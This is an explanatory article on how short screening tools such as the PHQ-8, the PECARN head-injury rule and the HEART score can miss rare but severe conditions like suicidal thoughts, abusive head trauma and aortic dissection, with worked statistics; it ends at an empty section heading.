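# How short risk screens handle rare but severe cases

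## What a short risk screen is and two ways it can miss

A short risk screen is a brief set of questions or tests that people use to decide which patients, suppliers or machines should get a full assessment. Those it flags go on to that assessment, and the rest, the screened-out group, go no further. Most short screens keep only part of a longer version, the full instrument, which may be a questionnaire, a battery of tests or a list of risks.

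The PHQ-2 consists of two questions about depression from the nine-question Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-9). *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic test accuracy* describes a two-step procedure in which only people who score above zero on those two questions answer the other seven. Businesses that buy cloud software can send a supplier the Cloud Security Alliance's CAIQ-Lite, a set of 138 security questions drawn from a longer questionnaire (*CCM-Lite and CAIQ-Lite*, 2026). OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, concentrates its testing for severe risks on three "tracked categories": biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities (*GPT-6.2 System Card*, 2026).

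Most of the terms for judging short risk screens come from medicine. *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules* (Cowley, Farewell and colleagues, 2019) describes rules that estimate the chance of a condition from a small number of indicators. Some identify people who very probably have the condition and need more tests. Others identify people who very probably don't have it and can be spared the tests. Chamberlain's teaching chapter on emergency medicine gives an example of a rule that does only the second, the pulmonary embolism rule-out criteria, which are eight signs of a possible blood clot in the lung. A patient with none of these signs, whom the doctor already thought unlikely to have a clot, needs no further testing for one. The rule doesn't indicate whether a patient with one or more signs needs tests, so its value depends on whether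 it is safe to skip them for the patients it clears.

### The case for keeping a screen short

A long form is little use if people skip it or fill it in carelessly. Edwards, Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Methods to increase response to postal and electronic questionnaires*, pooled randomised trials and found that shortening a postal form multiplied the odds of a reply by 1.58. At that rate, if 50% of recipients would return the long form, about 61% would return the short one. Shortening electronic forms multiplied the odds by a similar 1.51, but results varied widely between trials, and the lower end of the confidence interval was 1.06.

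Single studies sometimes show a larger gap. *Surely Shorter is Better?* (Hanson, Aizpurua and colleagues, 2025) cites a web survey in which 31% of people answered a 91-item version and only 19% answered a 359-item version. Those rates give a rough idea of how much accuracy a short version can lose and still find more cases. If the long version detected every case among the people who completed it, and people at risk were as likely to reply as anyone else, the short version would find more cases in total as long as it detected more than about 61% of the cases among its own respondents (19 divided by 31).

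Longer questionnaires can also produce worse data from the people who respond. Hanson and colleagues cite a comparison of two paper questionnaires in which people left 10% of items blank in a 24-page version and 6% in a 15-page version. The shorter version may have lacked the questions that people tend to skip, though. Roberts, Eva and colleagues, in *Data Quality in telephone surveys and the effect of questionnaire length*, found that questions asked later in an interview produced poorer data.

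Other experiments found much less benefit from shortening questionnaires. In Hanson and colleagues' own experiment in Austria, a 35-minute questionnaire drew only slightly more responses than a 50-minute one, with no clear gain in data quality. Bowling, Gibson and DeSimone (2022), in *Stop With the Questions Already!*, put the same scales at either the start or the end of a questionnaire with more than 300 items, and the scales performed about equally well in both places. In the five trials pooled in *Strategies to improve retention in randomised trials*, people returned short questionnaires about 4% more often than long ones, a difference that chance could explain. So the evidence supports brevity mainly as a way to get forms returned, and only weakly as a way to get better answers. It also comes from research surveys, which people can ignore without consequence, whereas a supplier that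 wants a contract has more reason to finish the form.

Saving the screener's time is a separate and probably stronger reason to keep a screen short. Chamberlain remarks that doctors in a busy clinic are unlikely to apply a rule with too many complicated variables. The Ottawa ankle rule, a brief checklist for deciding who needs an X-ray, shows what a short screen can achieve. Before it existed, emergency doctors ordered many X-rays that showed no fracture, mostly for patients in whom they already thought a fracture highly unlikely. Cowley and colleagues report that the rule reduced both X-rays and costs, and Chamberlain reports that the Ottawa ankle, foot and knee rules catch 98.5% to 100% of fractures. Sellers of supplier questionnaires make a similar argument. Christiansen (2019), in *Using The CAIQ-Lite to Assess Third Party Vendors*, calls lighter questionnaires "on-ramps" that let a buyer's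 risk review keep pace with its purchases. Christiansen was then marketing director of Whistic, which helped create the CAIQ-Lite, so this is an interested party's view, but slow reviews are a real problem.

A short screen still has to leave some questions out. *Maximising response to postal questionnaires*, a review of trials in health research, calls the trade-off between a comprehensive form and a short one inevitable, and found too little evidence to recommend any particular length.

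### Measuring what a screen catches

To find out how well a screen works, researchers give it to a group of people, use a more reliable method to establish which of them have the condition it screens for (the target outcome), and compare the two results. The two-by-two table below shows this comparison for an invented screen and 100,000 people, of whom 2,000 have the target outcome. The screen flags 98% of those 2,000 and 40% of everyone else.

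| | Has the target outcome | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,960 (true positives) | 39,200 (false positives) | 41,160 |
| Screened out | 40 (false negatives) | 58,800 (true negatives) | 58,840 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

Four measures come out of this table:

- *Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that the screen flags. Here it is 1,960 out of 2,000, or 98%.
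- *Specificity* is the share of people without the target outcome whom the screen passes. Here it is 58,800 out of 98,000, or 60%.
- *Negative predictive value* is the share of the screened-out group that is truly free of the target outcome. Here it is 58,800 out of 58,840, or 99.93%.
- The *base rate* is the share of the whole population that has the target outcome. Here it is 2%.

Negative predictive value is the figure that seems to answer the question a worried user would ask: if the screen passes someone, how safe is that person? But it depends heavily on the base rate. Write Se for sensitivity, Sp for specificity and p for the base rate:

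NPV = Sp(1 − p) / [Sp(1 − p) + (1 − Se)p]

When p is small, the term for missed cases, (1 − Se)p, is small even for a poor screen. In the invented population, a procedure that passed all 100,000 people without asking them anything would have a negative predictive value of 98%, because 98% of them do not have the target outcome.

Two studies of the PHQ-2 show how much the negative predictive value depends on how common depression is in the group screened. In *PHQ-9 and PHQ-2 for Screening Depression in Chinese Rural Elderly*, the two questions had a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 94% at a cut-off of 4. *An examination of the psychometric properties of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9)*, a study of a mixed population in the United States, reported 73% and 96% at a cut-off of 3, measured against the full PHQ-9. The screen missed more than a quarter of the cases in both studies,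 yet the negative predictive value was 98% in the Chinese study and 85% in the American one. The published figures imply that about 7% of the Chinese participants were depressed, whereas about 40% of the Americans scored as depressed on the PHQ-9.

The Chinese study also shows that a lower cut-off can catch cases of this kind. Lowering it from 4 to 2 raised sensitivity from 72% to 93% but reduced specificity from 94% to 82%, so the screen missed fewer people with depression but sent more people without it on to further questions.

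### Two kinds of miss

The 40 people in the lower left cell of the table are missed cases of the target outcome. Validation studies are designed to count such cases, and a designer who thinks 40 is too many can lower the cut-off.

A screen can also miss a harm it wasn't designed to find. The harm belongs to an omitted category if the screen has no item for it or the target outcome doesn't include it. The accuracy figures don't count that harm, because researchers assess a rule against the outcome they chose to predict. A person who has the omitted harm but not the target outcome is counted in the right-hand column of the table, with the healthy.

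The Ottawa subarachnoid haemorrhage rule, for example, is used to detect bleeding around the brain in people with a sudden headache. Chamberlain reports a sensitivity of 100%, but also repeats the developers' warning that it is "not an acute headache rule". Sudden headaches have other dangerous causes, such as a clot in the veins that drain the brain. Missing such a clot does not lower the rule's sensitivity, which is measured only on patients with bleeding around the brain. Depression questionnaires have the same problem. In *The diagnostic accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-2*, Thombs, Benedetti and colleagues (2014) planned to assess how well three versions of the questionnaire detect major depression. One of them, the PHQ-8, lacks the PHQ-9's question about thoughts of death and self-harm. A result on major depression cannot show how many people with such thoughts each version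 misses.

Suppose that 20 of the 98,000 people in the right-hand column for the invented screen have a rare and severe condition unrelated to any item on the screen. The screen flags them at the same 40% rate as everyone else without the target outcome, so eight go on to a full assessment and 12 do not. The table counts the 12 as correct results (true negatives) and the eight as errors (false positives).

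The loss barely changes the headline figures. The screened-out group of 58,840 now contains 52 people who will come to harm instead of 40, and the negative predictive value is 99.91% for all harm, compared with 99.93% for the target outcome alone. Sensitivity for the target outcome is still 98%.

Suppose that each target case counts as one unit of harm and each rare case as 100. The 40 missed target cases then add up to 40 units and the 12 missed rare cases to 1,200, which is thirty times as much. The total harm from all cases, missed or caught, is 4,000 units, half from the 2,000 target cases and half from the 20 rare ones. The missed cases account for 1,240 of those units, or 31%, even though the screen's sensitivity for the target outcome is 98%.

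The factor of 100 is an assumption, but the conclusion does not depend on it. The 12 rare cases outweigh the 40 common ones as long as each is more than about 3.3 times as harmful. The conclusion also holds if the screen detects some of the rare cases. If the rare condition shared enough symptoms with the target outcome for the screen to flag 80% of the rare cases, it would miss four, and those four would still cause ten times as much harm as the 40 common ones.

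Lowering the cut-off works well for the target outcome but does little for the rare cases. If a lower cut-off flagged 60% of the people without the target outcome instead of 40%, it would send another 19,600 of them to full assessment and pick up four more rare cases. That is one for every 4,900 extra assessments, the same yield as choosing people from that group at random. A new item that caught all 12 missed cases and flagged nobody else would do far more good. Yet the screen would score very slightly worse on the usual measures, because 12 true negatives would become false positives and specificity would fall from 60% to 59.99%.

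Ordinary validation studies are also too small to reveal the problem. Cowley and colleagues advise testing a rule on a new group that includes at least 100 cases of the outcome, and preferably 200. At a base rate of 2%, a study would need 5,000 people to include 100 cases of the target outcome. It would need 500,000 to include 100 cases of the rare condition. A study of 5,000 would include one such case on average, so even researchers who looked for the condition couldn't estimate how often the screen misses it.

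## How choosing items by their statistics drops rare signs

Designers can leave out a category of harm while they are still building the screen. They usually start with answers to the full instrument from a few hundred or a few thousand people, calculate how much each item contributes, and keep the items with the best figures. All the usual figures depend on how common a sign is, but they ignore its severity unless the designers add a weight for it.

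### Endorsement rates and correlations

The simplest filter is the endorsement rate, the share of people who answer yes. Designers often drop items that nearly everyone answers the same way, because such items do little to tell people apart. For a yes/no item with endorsement rate p, the variance of the answers (a measure of their spread) is p(1 − p). It peaks at 0.25, when half of people say yes, and falls to 0.0099 when 1% do.

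An item that very few people endorse has little variance, so it hardly affects the total score. If a screen has eight unrelated yes/no items that half of people endorse, adding a ninth unrelated item that 1% endorse raises the variance of the total from 2 to 2.0099. The eight-item and nine-item totals correlate at √(2/2.0099), or 0.998. This correlation would be the same whether the ninth item concerned a trivial complaint or a medical emergency.

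To help check that all the items measure the same thing, designers also look at the item-total correlation, the correlation between an item and the sum of the others. *Utility of PHQ-2, PHQ-8 and PHQ-9 for detecting major depression*, a validation study in Spanish primary care, set a minimum of 0.30 for a similar index of how well each item discriminates.

Rare items face a ceiling on any such correlation. The arithmetic is easiest for a yes/no outcome that a share q of people have, where q is larger than p. If a share s of people have both the sign and the outcome, the correlation is

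r = (s − pq) / √[p(1 − p)q(1 − q)]

The share with both cannot exceed the share with the sign, so s is at most p. Putting p in place of s gives the highest possible value:

r(max) = √[p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p))]

If one person in 1,000 has the sign and one in ten has the outcome, the correlation between the two can't exceed about 0.095, and it reaches that only if everyone with the sign is a case, meaning they have the outcome. Now suppose half of the cases and a fifth of everyone else say yes to a vague question. Its correlation with the outcome is 0.21, more than twice as high, even though only 22% of the people who say yes are cases.

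| Share with the sign | Variance | Highest possible correlation with an outcome that 10% have | Study size needed to expect 20 people with the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0010 | 0.095 | 20,000 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.30 | 2,000 |
| 5% | 0.0475 | 0.69 | 400 |
| 10% | 0.0900 | 1.00 | 200 |

With a correlation cut-off of 0.30 and an outcome that 10% of people have, any sign that fewer than about 1% of people have fails automatically. The general result is the same when items are correlated with a total score, although the formula differs because a total has many possible values instead of two. If the totals follow a bell curve, an item that 1% of people endorse cannot correlate with them above 0.27, and one that 0.1% endorse cannot correlate above 0.11. These limits are somewhat higher if the totals are strongly skewed.

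The ceiling applies to signs of the target outcome, and a sign of some other condition has an even lower correlation with that outcome. In the invented population described earlier, an item that identified exactly the 20 people with the rare and severe condition would have a correlation of −0.002 with the target outcome. A designer using that figure would rate the item slightly below one unrelated to the outcome.

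### Stepwise regression and partitioning

In backward stepwise regression, the designer puts all the candidate signs into one statistical model, removes the one that adds least, refits the model and repeats until every remaining sign passes a significance test. The test compares the size of a sign's apparent effect with its standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty. For a single sign, the standard error of the log odds ratio is √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d), where a, b, c and d are the numbers of people in the four cells of the two-by-two table, so one very small cell is enough to make the standard error large.

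In a hypothetical study of 2,000 patients, 200 have the outcome. Three patients have a rare sign, and one of them is a case. The odds of the outcome are about 4.5 times as high with the sign as without it. The log of that ratio is 1.51 and its standard error is 1.23, so the test statistic is 1.2. This is well short of the usual threshold of 1.96, so the sign is dropped. In a study ten times as large with the same proportions, the statistic would be 3.9 and the sign would be kept.

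The test checks only whether the association could be chance, and with one case among three patients it easily could be. But a designer who then leaves the sign out is treating a lack of evidence as evidence that the sign doesn't matter. The calculation can also fail if all three patients are cases, because the estimated odds ratio is then infinite and some statistics packages drop the sign from the model.

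Recursive partitioning builds a rule as a tree of yes/no questions. The software splits the patients on whichever sign best separates cases from non-cases, then does the same within each resulting group. Designers usually set a minimum group size to keep it from building branches on a handful of patients. With a minimum of 20, a sign found in five of 5,000 patients cannot form a branch, even if all five are cases.

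Even without a minimum size, the sign would be unlikely to be chosen for an early split. Splits are commonly scored by how much they reduce Gini impurity, the chance that two patients drawn at random from a group differ in outcome. For a yes/no outcome, the share of impurity that a split removes equals the square of the correlation given above. In the earlier example, the perfect rare sign removes 0.9% of the impurity and the vague question removes 4.6%. The rare sign has a better chance further down the tree, in groups where few cases remain, but those groups are smaller, so the minimum size is more likely to exclude it.

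Designers can overrule all these procedures. *Clinical prediction rules for assisting diagnosis* (Sanders, 2016) describes a score for emergency patients with chest pain. Backward stepwise regression on 1,974 patients left six predictors. The developers then added a seventh that had not been statistically significant, because clinicians found the score hard to accept without it. This predictor was existing heart disease or several risk factors for it in patients aged 50 or under.

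### The question about suicidal thoughts

Question 9 of the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire asks how often, in the last two weeks, people have thought they would be better off dead or thought of hurting themselves. Answers run from "not at all" to "nearly every day".

Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2025), in *Derivation of a 3-Item Patient Health Questionnaire as a Shortened Survey*, tested what happens to this question when items are chosen by statistics alone. They had PHQ-9 answers from 96,234 American adults and wanted fewer questions because each one in a population survey can cost $750 to $1,000 or more. They used item response theory, which models each answer as depending on an underlying level of depression, and estimated how much information each question gives about that level. In the simplest such model for yes/no items, an item's information at a given level is proportional to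 P(1 − P), where P is the chance that a person at that level says yes. This is small when P is close to zero, so rare signs are at a disadvantage here too.

The question about suicidal thoughts ranked seventh of the nine PHQ-9 questions, with an information value of 0.94 compared with 1.83 for depressed mood. The software then chose the best set of questions for each length from one to eight, and none of the sets with six or fewer questions included the one about suicidal thoughts. By the usual measures, those sets lost very little. The six-question version had scores that correlated at 0.98 with the full PHQ-9, and flagged 98% of the people who scored 10 or more on the full version.

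Ishihara and colleagues had earlier used the same approach on a different group and found the suicidal-thoughts question the most informative. Perlis and colleagues attribute the difference to the people studied, because suicidal thoughts are much less common in the general population than among patients in clinical trials. They add that their short version is for general surveys and that a clinical assessment still has to cover suicide risk. A screen whose items were chosen using survey data would lack this question when used in a clinic, where it was most informative.

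The two-step use of the PHQ-9 described earlier keeps question 9 on the form, but many people never see it. When Perlis and colleagues tested a version that required a score above 2 on the first two questions, about 22% of respondents would have gone on to the full form. The rest, including anyone who had suicidal thoughts but reported little low mood or loss of interest, would not have reached question 9.

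### Why the PHQ-8 leaves it out

Statistics were not the original reason for leaving the suicidal-thoughts question out of the PHQ-8. Choosing by statistics would probably have removed a different question. In the analysis by Perlis and colleagues, the best eight-question version dropped the sleep question. The suicidal-thoughts question also passed the 0.30 minimum in the Spanish study.

The PHQ-8 leaves out the question about thoughts of self-harm for a practical reason. *Item Response Patterns on the Patient Health Questionnaire-8* traces the scale to a 2006 American telephone health survey, whose interviewers might not have been able to help someone who reported such thoughts. *The PHQ-8 as a measure of current depression in the general population* (2009) covers 198,678 participants in that survey. Other researchers have since left the question out for similar reasons. Do, Rosenberg and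 colleagues (2014), in *Excess Burden of Depression among HIV-Infected Persons Receiving Medical Care*, explain that not all their interviewers were trained mental health providers. Kandola, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Digitally managing depression*, a trial of a phone app, say that researchers prefer the PHQ-8 when contact with patients is remote. The concern is reasonable, because a survey that asks about suicidal thoughts but does not act on the answer may leave a person in danger.

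Researchers have used statistics to argue that dropping the question about suicidal thoughts does no harm. CamCOPS's *Patient Health Questionnaire 8-item depression scale (PHQ-8)*, a manual page for psychiatric assessment software, repeats the developers' remark that the omitted question is "by far the least frequently endorsed". Do and colleagues and Kandola and colleagues similarly argue that so few people say yes that leaving the question out barely changes the score. Both teams, however, studied people with far more depression than the general population. In the HIV study, 12.4% of patients had current major depression, about three times the general rate. Participants in the app trial began with an average PHQ-8 score of about 16 out of 24. Suicidal thoughts are unlikely to be as rare in such groups as in the general population.

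The reassurance is justified for depression. *Equivalency of the diagnostic accuracy of the PHQ-8 and PHQ-9* (Wu, Levis and colleagues, 2019) pooled individual data from 54 studies with 16,742 participants, of whom 2,097 had major depression. Scores on the two versions correlated at 0.996. At the standard cut-off of 10, specificity hardly differed, but the PHQ-8's sensitivity was 0.03 lower, so it would miss about three more of every 100 people with major depression.

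The correlation of 0.996 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two totals share eight of their nine questions and would correlate highly whatever the ninth was about. The sensitivity figures are better evidence because they come from comparison with diagnostic interviews, but they cover only major depression. Wu and colleagues respond to the concern about suicide risk by saying that most people who answer yes to question 9 are not suicidal.

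### What the question predicts

*Risk of Suicide Attempt and Suicide Death* (Simon et al., 2016) linked 1.2 million questionnaires from 509,945 outpatients in four American health systems to medical records and death certificates. Within two years, about 0.5% of those who had answered "not at all" to the question attempted suicide, compared with about 3.5% of those who had answered "nearly every day". For deaths by suicide, the figures were about 0.04% and 0.19%.

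Adjusting for depression severity, as measured by the other eight questions, only slightly weakened the link between question 9 and later suicide attempts or deaths. This is the most direct evidence that the PHQ-8, which leaves out question 9, loses a good deal of information for predicting suicide, even though the question adds almost nothing to a measure of depression.

Fewer than 2% of patients with any positive answer attempted suicide within two years. Simon and colleagues compare the roughly 3% risk among patients with frequent thoughts to the risk of stroke in outpatients with atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) and high blood pressure. Doctors routinely treat such patients to prevent strokes, although most would never have one. A low probability of harm is therefore a poor reason to discard the question, though it does mean that a positive answer should not be treated as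 a prediction.

Most of these questionnaires came from patients already in mental health treatment. Clinicians usually saw the answers and could act on them, which probably makes the question look less predictive than it is, because successful help would have prevented some attempts.

Even screens that keep the question miss many people who later attempt or die by suicide. Of the 1,145 suicide attempts that Simon and colleagues found within 30 days of a questionnaire, 39% followed an answer of "not at all", as did 36% of the 78 suicide deaths. Among patients of the US veterans' health service who filled in the PHQ-9 in the year to September 2010, 310 died by suicide by the end of September 2011, and 71.6% of them had most recently answered "not at all". Patients in that group who reported more frequent thoughts still had a higher risk of suicide, even after adjustment for the other eight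 questions. *Risk for Suicide Attempts Assessed Using the Patient Health Questionnaire–9* reports that 67.9% of adolescents who attempted suicide within a year had not given a positive answer to the question.

Question 9 of the PHQ-9 misses some people partly because it covers only the last two weeks. *Suicide Risk Screening in a Diverse Cohort of Youth* (Fatima, Prichett and colleagues, 2025) compared the PHQ-9 with a dedicated suicide screen of four yes/no questions in 309 people aged 11 to 24 with diabetes. The dedicated screen flagged 34 people, and question 9 picked up only 19 of them. But one of the four questions asks whether the person has ever attempted suicide. Without that question, question 9 picked up 11 of 12 flagged patients with type 1 diabetes and six of seven with type 2. These numbers are small, and the comparison is with another screen, not with later attempts. They still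 suggest that most of the gap came from the lack of a question about the past, and little from patients who hid current thoughts on one form and reported them on the other.

Some evidence suggests that the depression questions also help identify people at risk of suicide. Healio's *Common depression screening tool 'better than expected' for identifying suicidal ideation* (2023) reports research by the psychologist Craig Bryan in which the PHQ-9 identified patients who would attempt suicide in the next three months better than questions specifically about suicidal thoughts did. Depression scores would therefore still lead a clinic that uses the PHQ-8 to follow up some of the people at risk. But the clinic would have no record of their suicidal thoughts, and it would miss anyone who had such thoughts with few other symptoms.

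### When overall accuracy stays the same

Designers often compare a short version with the original by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case. Sanders and colleagues show how much this comparison can miss. They simplified the chest-pain score mentioned above, which doctors add up by hand and which has seven predictors with different weights, two of them negative. One simpler version used equal weights, one used four predictors, and one made both changes. In a separate group of 909 patients, 133 of whom had a heart attack or other major cardiac event within 30 days, the AUC was 0.75 for the original and 0.74 to 0.75 for the simpler versions.

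The versions differed much more in practice. Doctors use the score together with a heart tracing and a blood test, and the researchers set each version's cut-off so that the combination caught about 99% of cases. The original version then classed 50% of patients as low risk and suitable for early discharge. The equal-weight version classed 41% as low risk, the four-predictor version 42%, and the version with both changes only 22%.

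In this case, the simpler versions gave more false alarms but didn't miss more cases. The original missed two of the 133 patients, and the simpler versions missed two, one and none. This was because the researchers held sensitivity fixed and let the number of discharges fall. When they raised the cut-off of the simplest version by one point, it classed 43% of patients as low risk but missed three cases instead of none. Simplifying doesn't always add this many false alarms. Sanders cites the Wells score for blood clots in the lung, whose equal-weight version safely cleared as many patients as the original.

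The AUC is even less sensitive to the loss of a rare kind of case. It is an average over all cases, so each kind counts in proportion to how common it is. Suppose 1% of cases are of a rare and severe kind, and the full instrument always ranks them above the non-cases, while the short version ranks them no better than chance. The AUC for these cases falls from 1 to 0.5, but the overall AUC falls by only 0.005.

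## How outcome definitions and exclusions leave out whole conditions

Before designers choose a rule's items, they decide which outcome it should predict and which patients to study, and these decisions can leave out a whole condition. If a condition is not part of the outcome, or people who have it are not in the study, even a very large study gives designers no statistical grounds for keeping the condition's signs. Child abuse is at least partly missing for this reason from a well-known rule for head injuries, as are tears in the aorta from a widely used score for chest pain.

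### The PECARN rule for head injuries

A CT scan quickly shows whether a child has bleeding in the brain, but it exposes the child to radiation. Ugalde, Chaudhari and colleagues (2022), in *Validation of Prediction Rules for Computed Tomography Use in Children*, put the lifetime risk of a solid cancer from one head scan at up to 1 in 960. They estimate that American emergency departments assess more than 650,000 children a year for a possible brain injury and scan about half of them. Fewer than 10% of the scanned children have a brain injury.

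The Pediatric Emergency Care Applied Research Network (PECARN) developed a rule to identify children with head injuries who can safely go without a scan. *Identification of children at very low risk of clinically-important brain injuries* (2009) covers 42,412 children who came to 25 North American emergency departments within 24 hours of injury. All were awake and scored 14 or 15 on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures consciousness from 3 to 15.

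The researchers counted a brain injury as clinically important if the child died of it, had brain surgery, needed a breathing tube for more than 24 hours or spent at least two nights in hospital because of it. Only 376 children (0.9%) had such an injury, and 60 had surgery. The rule has six items for each age group:

| Under 2 years | 2 years and over |
|---|---|
| Altered mental state, such as drowsiness or agitation | Altered mental state, such as drowsiness or agitation |
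| Unconscious for five seconds or more | Any loss of consciousness |
| Swelling on the scalp, other than on the forehead | Vomiting |
| A skull fracture that the doctor can feel or cannot rule out by touch | Signs of a fracture at the base of the skull |
| Not acting normally, according to a parent | Severe headache |
| Severe mechanism, such as a fall of more than 3 feet | Severe mechanism, such as a fall of more than 5 feet |

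A child with none of the signs for their age group is at very low risk, and the doctor can normally skip the scan.

The rule has done very well in later testing. *PECARN prediction rules for CT imaging of children* (Holmes, Yen and colleagues, 2024) tested it on 19,999 children with minor head injuries at six American hospitals. It flagged all 42 children under 2 who had a clinically important injury, and 168 of the 170 older ones. The two children it missed stayed in hospital for observation, and neither needed brain surgery. The rule rated 8,957 children, or 45%, as low risk.

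### Children who may have been victims of abuse

Those figures do not cover children whose doctors strongly suspected abuse, because Holmes and colleagues excluded them. In Ugalde and colleagues' protocol for the study, one sign of strong suspicion was a doctor's order for X-rays of the whole skeleton. The protocol also excluded children with penetrating wounds, brain tumours, bleeding disorders, shunts (tubes that drain fluid from the brain), some neurological conditions, injuries more than 24 hours old or scans from another hospital.

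It is less clear whether the original 2009 study excluded suspected abuse. Ugalde and colleagues say that their criteria match the original ones. But two papers list the original exclusions without mentioning abuse: *A prospective observational study to assess the diagnostic accuracy of clinical decision rules* (Babl, Lyttle and colleagues, 2014), which covers children's head injuries, and *Palpable signs of skull fractures on physical examination and depressed skull fractures*, a later analysis of the original study's data. The original study may therefore have included some abused children, but its main figures do not separate them from the rest.

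There is good reason to treat these children separately, because the rules rely on an accurate history and examination. *The PECARN TBI Rules Do Not Apply to Abusive Head Trauma* (Magana and Kuppermann, 2017) makes this point, and Kuppermann also led the original study. Core EM's *Validation of the Pittsburgh Infant Brain Injury Score for Abusive Head Trauma* identifies two items for children under 2 that may be unreliable in cases of abuse: how the injury happened, and whether the parents think the child is acting normally. A carer who has shaken a baby may describe a short fall and say that the baby has been fine since. If the baby is alert and has no marks on the head, the doctor may find none of the six signs.

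Suspected abuse is rare among children with head injuries, but the injuries are often severe. *External validation of the Scandinavian guidelines for management* of children's head injuries reports 112 cases among 20,137 children in Australia and New Zealand (0.6%). Babl, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2019), in *Paediatric abusive head trauma in the emergency department*, found that children with suspected or confirmed abusive head injuries had a higher risk of abnormal scans, intensive care and death. *Identification and Evaluation of Non-Accidental Trauma in the Pediatric Population* puts the death rate from abusive head trauma at about 25%. That figure includes children who arrive gravely ill, whom no doctor would assess with a rule for minor injuries, so the rate is probably much lower among children who seem well.

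The 2024 validation does not report sensitivity for abused children, and it may also have overlooked some of them. Abused children could still take part if nobody suspected the abuse. To find missed injuries among children sent home, the researchers contacted their guardians between one week and three months later, but in a case of abuse, the guardian could be the person who caused the injury. The protocol calls for checking medical records when researchers could not reach a guardian, but if a guardian answered and wrongly reported that the child was well, a missed injury could be counted as a success.

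Adding the excluded children might not have changed the overall result much, even if the rule worked badly for them. Suppose the study had enrolled another 110 children with suspected abuse, about the same 0.6% share as in Australia and New Zealand. Suppose also that 20 of them had a clinically important injury and the rule missed five of those 20. Missed cases would rise from two to seven, but sensitivity across both age groups would fall only from 99.1% to 97.0%. Only separate results for the children with suspected abuse would show that the rule had caught just 75% of their clinically important injuries.

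The definition of a clinically important injury also leaves out small bleeds that need no treatment or long hospital stay. That makes sense after an accidental fall, but in an abused baby the same bleed may be the best evidence that the baby is in danger at home. JournalFeed's *Is PECARN Safe to Use Under 3 Months?* summarises research on very young babies in which the rule was highly sensitive for clinically important injuries, but the rate of brain injuries visible on CT was 5.1% in the low-risk group. Doctors may have ordered some of those scans because they suspected abuse, so the rate could be lower among babies with ordinary bumps.

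### One-way and two-way rules

Babl and colleagues' 2014 paper compares PECARN with two other rules for children's head injuries, CATCH from Canada and CHALICE from the United Kingdom. The three differ in how they deal with abuse and in what a doctor following them should do.

| | PECARN | CATCH | CHALICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Find children who can skip a scan | Decide whether to scan | Decide whether to scan |
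| Suspected abuse | Excluded from the 2024 validation if suspicion was strong | Excluded from the original study | An item on the rule |
| Main outcome | Death, brain surgery, more than 24 hours on a breathing tube, or two nights in hospital with an injury on CT | Death or need for a procedure such as brain surgery within seven days | Death, brain surgery or a marked abnormality on CT |

CATCH and CHALICE are two-way rules, meaning the result is either to scan or not to scan. PECARN is a one-way rule, like the rule-out criteria for lung clots described earlier. A child with one or more of its signs does not necessarily need a scan, and the doctor may watch the child for a few hours instead. Babl et al. (2017) give this difference in purpose as one reason the three rules cannot be compared directly.

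If doctors scanned every child with at least one PECARN sign, many of the scans would be unnecessary. In the 2024 validation, 11,042 children (55%) had at least one sign, but only 210 of them had a clinically important injury. In the original study, doctors using their own judgement scanned 35% of children.

Suspected abuse is a reason to scan in CHALICE, but an abuse item in PECARN could only stop the rule from clearing the child, and the doctor would still have to decide what to do next. Either item would prompt the doctor to think about abuse at the bedside, which an exclusion in a research paper does not do.

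### Chest pain and tears in the aorta

The HEART score helps emergency doctors decide which adults with chest pain can safely go home. The letters stand for history, electrocardiogram (ECG, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity), age, risk factors and troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. Doctors score each part from 0 to 2, and a total of 3 or less counts as low risk. The score predicts major cardiac events within about six weeks, usually defined as a heart attack, a procedure to open or bypass a blocked heart artery, or death.

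An aortic dissection can also cause chest pain. It is a tear in the inner lining of the body's main artery that lets blood force the layers of the wall apart. Doctors group it with bleeding within the wall and penetrating ulcers under the name acute aortic syndrome. Without treatment, the risk of death rises by 1% to 2% an hour.

HEART predicts an outcome that does not include acute aortic syndrome. Many studies count deaths from any cause, so a patient who dies of an aortic dissection may still count as a case. But a patient who survives emergency aortic surgery normally doesn't, even if the score had rated that patient as low risk.

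In *A missed diagnosis of acute aortic syndrome is associated with ischaemic ECG changes*, Schönbeck, Björkelund and colleagues (2025) searched the records of 630,275 visits to eight emergency departments in southern Sweden. They found 98 patients with acute aortic syndrome, of whom 54 had come in mainly for chest pain. If one visit in 20 had been for chest pain, about one chest-pain patient in 580 would have had the syndrome. At that rate, the group of 909 patients in which researchers compared the simplified chest-pain scores described earlier would have included one or two people with the syndrome.

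Doctors at first missed the diagnosis in 16 of the 98 patients. They sent two home and admitted the other 14 without a scan that could detect the condition. The median time to diagnosis was 19 hours for these 16 patients and two hours for the rest. Within 90 days, 38% of the missed group had died, compared with 18% of the others, but with so few patients this difference could be due to chance.

Doctors first diagnosed seven of the 16 missed patients with a heart attack or a related condition. Missed patients were also more likely to have ECG changes like those a heart attack causes. The paper reports these changes in 43% of missed patients in one place and in seven of 13 in another, compared with about 15% of patients diagnosed at the first visit. One patient in their seventies had intense chest pain and a slightly abnormal ECG. Doctors examined the heart's arteries and found them normal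 before a CT scan revealed the dissection.

Schönbeck and colleagues show how a rare condition can be mistaken for a common one with similar symptoms. They did not test the HEART score, so their study does not show that the score caused any of these misses. Several of these patients might have scored as high risk on HEART, since ECG changes and raised troponin both add points. They would then have had further tests and treatment for the wrong condition. Drugs that prevent clotting, a standard treatment for heart attacks, can make a dissection worse.

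HEART could more easily have cleared a patient like one the Swedish doctors sent home. That patient, in their forties, had chest pain but normal troponin and no ECG changes typical of a heart attack. The doctors diagnosed gastritis (an inflamed stomach lining), but the patient came back the same day with worse pain caused by a dissection.

### Whether stating the limits is enough

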